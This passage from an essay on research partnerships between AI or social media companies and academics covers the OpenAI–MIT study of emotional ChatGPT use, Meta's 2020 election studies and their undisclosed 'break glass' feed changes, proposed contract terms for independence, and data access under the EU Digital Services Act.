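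The two studies were more informative together than either would have been alone. In an earlier sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most of the classifiers found emotional content 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. But when the trial assigned voice or text at random, voice users showed no clear sign of being more emotional. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Without the trial, the difference in the sample could easily have been mistaken for an effect of voice itself. An outside team could have run a small trial with its own chatbot, but it couldn't have compared the result with how people ordinarily use ChatGPT.

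### Who controlled the ChatGPT studies

OpenAI's researchers analysed the platform data alone, and the MIT team only advised on the survey questions. Nobody at OpenAI read the conversations for this analysis. An automated process returned the classifiers' labels and kept none of the text, which protected users' privacy but meant that nobody could check a surprising label against the conversation. The researchers had tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples. They also surveyed 4,076 users and could compare the answers of about 400 with their mostly English conversations. Within this smaller group, the classifiers flagged more emotional content from users who considered ChatGPT a friend. The classifiers therefore evidently measure something relevant, but outsiders can't tell how often they are wrong.

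The MIT team conducted the trial, according to the joint summary, but the statement of contributions in Phang and colleagues' paper describes OpenAI and MIT as working closely together to design it, run it and analyse the results. The statement is probably more accurate because it is the formal record of who did what. If so, the trial was less independent than a reader of the summary would assume. Both organisations applied for ethics approval, and an outside body, the WCG review board, granted it. They registered their research questions in advance, and participants agreed to let them analyse individual conversations closely.

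OpenAI and MIT each led one paper, but the same eleven people wrote both, so neither paper is an independent check on the other. The statement of contributions doesn't cover who paid for the trial or who could have stopped publication. OpenAI published a link between heavy use and emotional dependence, even though it reflects badly on its product. That is some evidence of good faith, but it doesn't show whether the MIT team could have published a worse result over OpenAI's objection.

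### Meta and the 2020 election

Meta, then called Facebook, had settled more of these matters in advance for a much larger project. In August 2020 it announced that it would work with outside academics to study how Facebook and Instagram affected political attitudes during the US election (Facebook, 2020). Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and picked 15 colleagues. UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* sets out the terms. The academics proposed and selected the questions and designs, and Meta could refuse a design only for legal or privacy reasons or because it wasn't feasible. Meta could not censor findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the text.

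The academics also took no money from Meta, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin, watched the work throughout as an independent observer, or rapporteur, who could comment on it publicly. Registering the analyses in advance also stopped either side from choosing the most convenient one after seeing the results.

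The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Three experiments had changed what consenting users saw. One replaced the usual algorithmic feed with posts in chronological order. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports that over three months this exposed people to more political and untrustworthy content but didn't significantly change how polarised they were or how much they knew about politics. In another experiment, removing reshared posts lowered political knowledge and didn't reduce polarisation.

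Wagner concluded that the studies were rigorous, transparent and ethical, but that the project "is not a model for future industry academy collaborations", as quoted by an interviewer in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics had "independence by permission". Meta held all the data and provided only certain kinds, Wagner explains in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Facebook's Algorithm Is 'Influential' but Doesn't Necessarily Change Beliefs, Researchers Say*. Academics can't request a record they don't know exists, and can't easily dispute a company's claim that a study design isn't feasible.

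Meta could also influence the order of the work. Its researchers expected the feed experiments to show no large effects and pushed to finish those papers first, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*. Wagner points out that one could see this as an attempt to make the first headlines reassuring and so weaken the case for regulation. The terms gave academics control over each paper's conclusions, but a company can still affect public debate by having the mildest results come out first. The series was planned to include 16 studies, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. The sixth on the list in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* came out in December 2024, more than four years after the election.

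### Sixty-three changes to the news feed

While the experiments were running, around the start of November 2020, Meta made 63 "break glass" changes to Facebook's news feed. These emergency measures were meant to make untrustworthy election news less visible. The 2023 paper on the chronological feed didn't report them. Chhandak Bagchi and Przemek Grabowicz, then both at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, and their colleagues raised the problem in a letter to *Science* in September 2024. They estimated that the changes cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%, according to University College Dublin, where Grabowicz now works. The share of untrustworthy news in Facebook's feed rose again in March 2021.

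Suppose, for example, that the usual feed shows people 100 untrustworthy posts and a chronological feed shows them 90. If emergency measures cut the usual feed's total by 24% and don't affect the chronological feed, the totals become 76 and 90. The researchers would then report that the chronological feed increases untrustworthy content by 18%, although without the emergency measures it would reduce that content by 10%.

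The original study can reasonably be defended. The researchers assigned the feeds at random and compared them over the same period, so the result holds for the feed that Facebook users had at that election. A company will probably take emergency measures at other elections too. But some people wrongly took the result as a verdict on Facebook's ordinary algorithm. The finding on polarisation might also have been different with that algorithm, and nobody can test this now. Munger (2025), in *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, sees a more general tension in the project between precise estimates and knowledge that applies widely.

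Critics saw the episode as confirming Wagner's point. Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* argues that science "cannot rely on the whims of its subjects" and that Meta shouldn't decide when and to whom it discloses such measures. The project's safeguards did little here, because registering an analysis in advance doesn't stop the company from changing the product, and the final say over a paper is of limited use to academics who lack a full record of what the company changed.

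Studies of chatbots are at least as exposed to this problem, because companies update their models often. When GPT-4o changed during the persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues could treat the new version as a separate model because they knew which version each participant had talked to.

### Terms to settle before the work starts

The two projects suggest six matters that academics and a company should agree on in writing.

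| Term | What it protects against | Meta and the 2020 election | OpenAI and MIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | The company avoids awkward subjects | Academics chose, and Meta could refuse on limited grounds | They designed the trial together |
| Data access | The company selects or misdescribes the evidence | Meta held the data and provided certain kinds | Both analysed the trial, but only OpenAI analysed the platform data |
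| Right to publish | Unwelcome results disappear or come out late | Academics had the final say, but Meta influenced the order | They published together, without setting out who could object |
| Funding | Researchers soften results to keep an income | Meta didn't pay the academics | The statement of contributions doesn't cover it |
| Ethics review | Participants come to harm or don't know they are in an experiment | Users consented to the experiments | An outside board approved the trial |
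| Disclosure of interests | Readers can't allow for bias | An outside observer published an assessment | The papers give each researcher's employer |

On paper, Meta's terms were stronger, particularly on publication. OpenAI and MIT did better on data access in one respect, because the MIT team could work directly with the trial's results. But no academic could check the evidence from millions of ordinary conversations, which only OpenAI could supply.

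A partial remedy is possible because the trial's participants agreed to close analysis of their 31,857 conversations. With permission, independent readers could label a few thousand of these and compare their labels with the classifiers' labels. That would give an error rate without exposing any ordinary user's conversations. OpenAI has published the classifiers' instructions, so other researchers can also test them on conversations of their own.

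Refusing a company's money is probably the easiest of the six terms to meet, but it protects independence less than it appears to. For many academics, exclusive data is worth more than a consulting fee because it leads to papers in *Science* and *Nature*. An academic who hopes to get the next dataset has a reason not to embarrass the company, even if a public grant pays their salary. A company could reduce this pressure by promising access for a fixed period and letting an outside body choose who gets it.

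A contract that promises academics the right to publish also needs to set a timetable. It could give the company 30 days to point out factual errors and confidential details, after which the academics may publish whether or not the company agrees. It could also require all the main results to be published together, or in an order that both sides agree on before anyone sees the results.

Disclosure should cover the product as well as the people involved. Academics need a dated list of every change to the feed or model during the study, including changes the company considers irrelevant. Such a list would have included Meta's 63 changes, so the researchers could have reported results separately for the periods before and after the start of November.

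Ethics review matters even when a company could legally experiment on its users without asking them. Phang and colleagues believe that users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, which is one reason they recruited paid volunteers for the trial. Volunteers with assigned topics and voices may behave differently from people who seek out a chatbot when they are lonely, but it seems right to accept that limitation when studying a possible psychological harm.

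### What companies can fairly refuse

Companies have good reasons for some limits on sharing data with academics. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and debts, and removing names from a conversation often doesn't hide who wrote it. An academic affiliation also doesn't guarantee that data will stay safe. In 2018 journalists revealed that an app made by a Cambridge University researcher had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and that the data had ended up with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

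Security is a strong reason to restrict access to unreleased models and to delay publishing a method that gets a chatbot to help with a dangerous task, but a much weaker reason to withhold figures on how lonely users feel. Trade secrets cover some of what academics want to know, such as how a company trained its model, but companies sometimes claim more secrecy than they need. OpenAI published the instructions that made one chatbot voice engaging and another neutral, with no obvious harm to its business.

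Privacy, trade secrets and technical limits do not justify giving a company a veto over researchers' conclusions. To protect privacy, the company could keep raw conversations on its own computers, where approved academics could run their own analyses and take away only totals. To protect trade secrets, it could check a draft for confidential details. If it says a request is technically impossible, an independent engineer could look at the system and check whether this is true.

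### Research without a partnership

Many studies need a company's model but not its data, and access to a model is much easier to get. Credits like those the debate researchers received don't usually give the company a say over the results. They let a researcher use a model much as a paying customer would, but not see how real users behave. The company can also withdraw the model before anyone has repeated the experiment.

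Researchers can also collect their own data. Velez and colleagues, for example, ran their own chatbot service, so they could decide who received which version and when it changed. Others could ask ChatGPT users to download and donate their chat histories. People who agree may be unusual, and the heaviest emotional users may be the least willing, but the researchers would know what data they had and wouldn't need the company's approval to publish.

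Testing a model for dangerous behaviour can break the company's terms of use, which commonly forbid attempts to get round safeguards. A researcher who does this to find out whether the safeguards work could lose their account. Many software firms promise not to sue people who look for security flaws in good faith and report them privately. A similar promise from AI companies would need to cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits. It would also need to cover flaws other than security holes, such as a chatbot that encourages emotional dependence.

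It is hard to know how much research companies prevent, because a refused request rarely leads to a publication. OpenAI and Meta agreed to their projects, so these examples probably make companies look more open than they are. Outsiders could judge this better if companies published how many requests they receive and why they refuse the ones they do.

Access required by law would answer Wagner's objection more directly. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers obtain internal data from very large online platforms to study certain risks to society. A regulator assesses the researcher and sends the request, so the company doesn't choose who studies it. The company can ask for changes to the request if handing over the data would create serious security problems or reveal trade secrets, but it has to propose another way to provide suitable data. The law was written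 for social networks, online shops and search engines, and a chatbot doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories.
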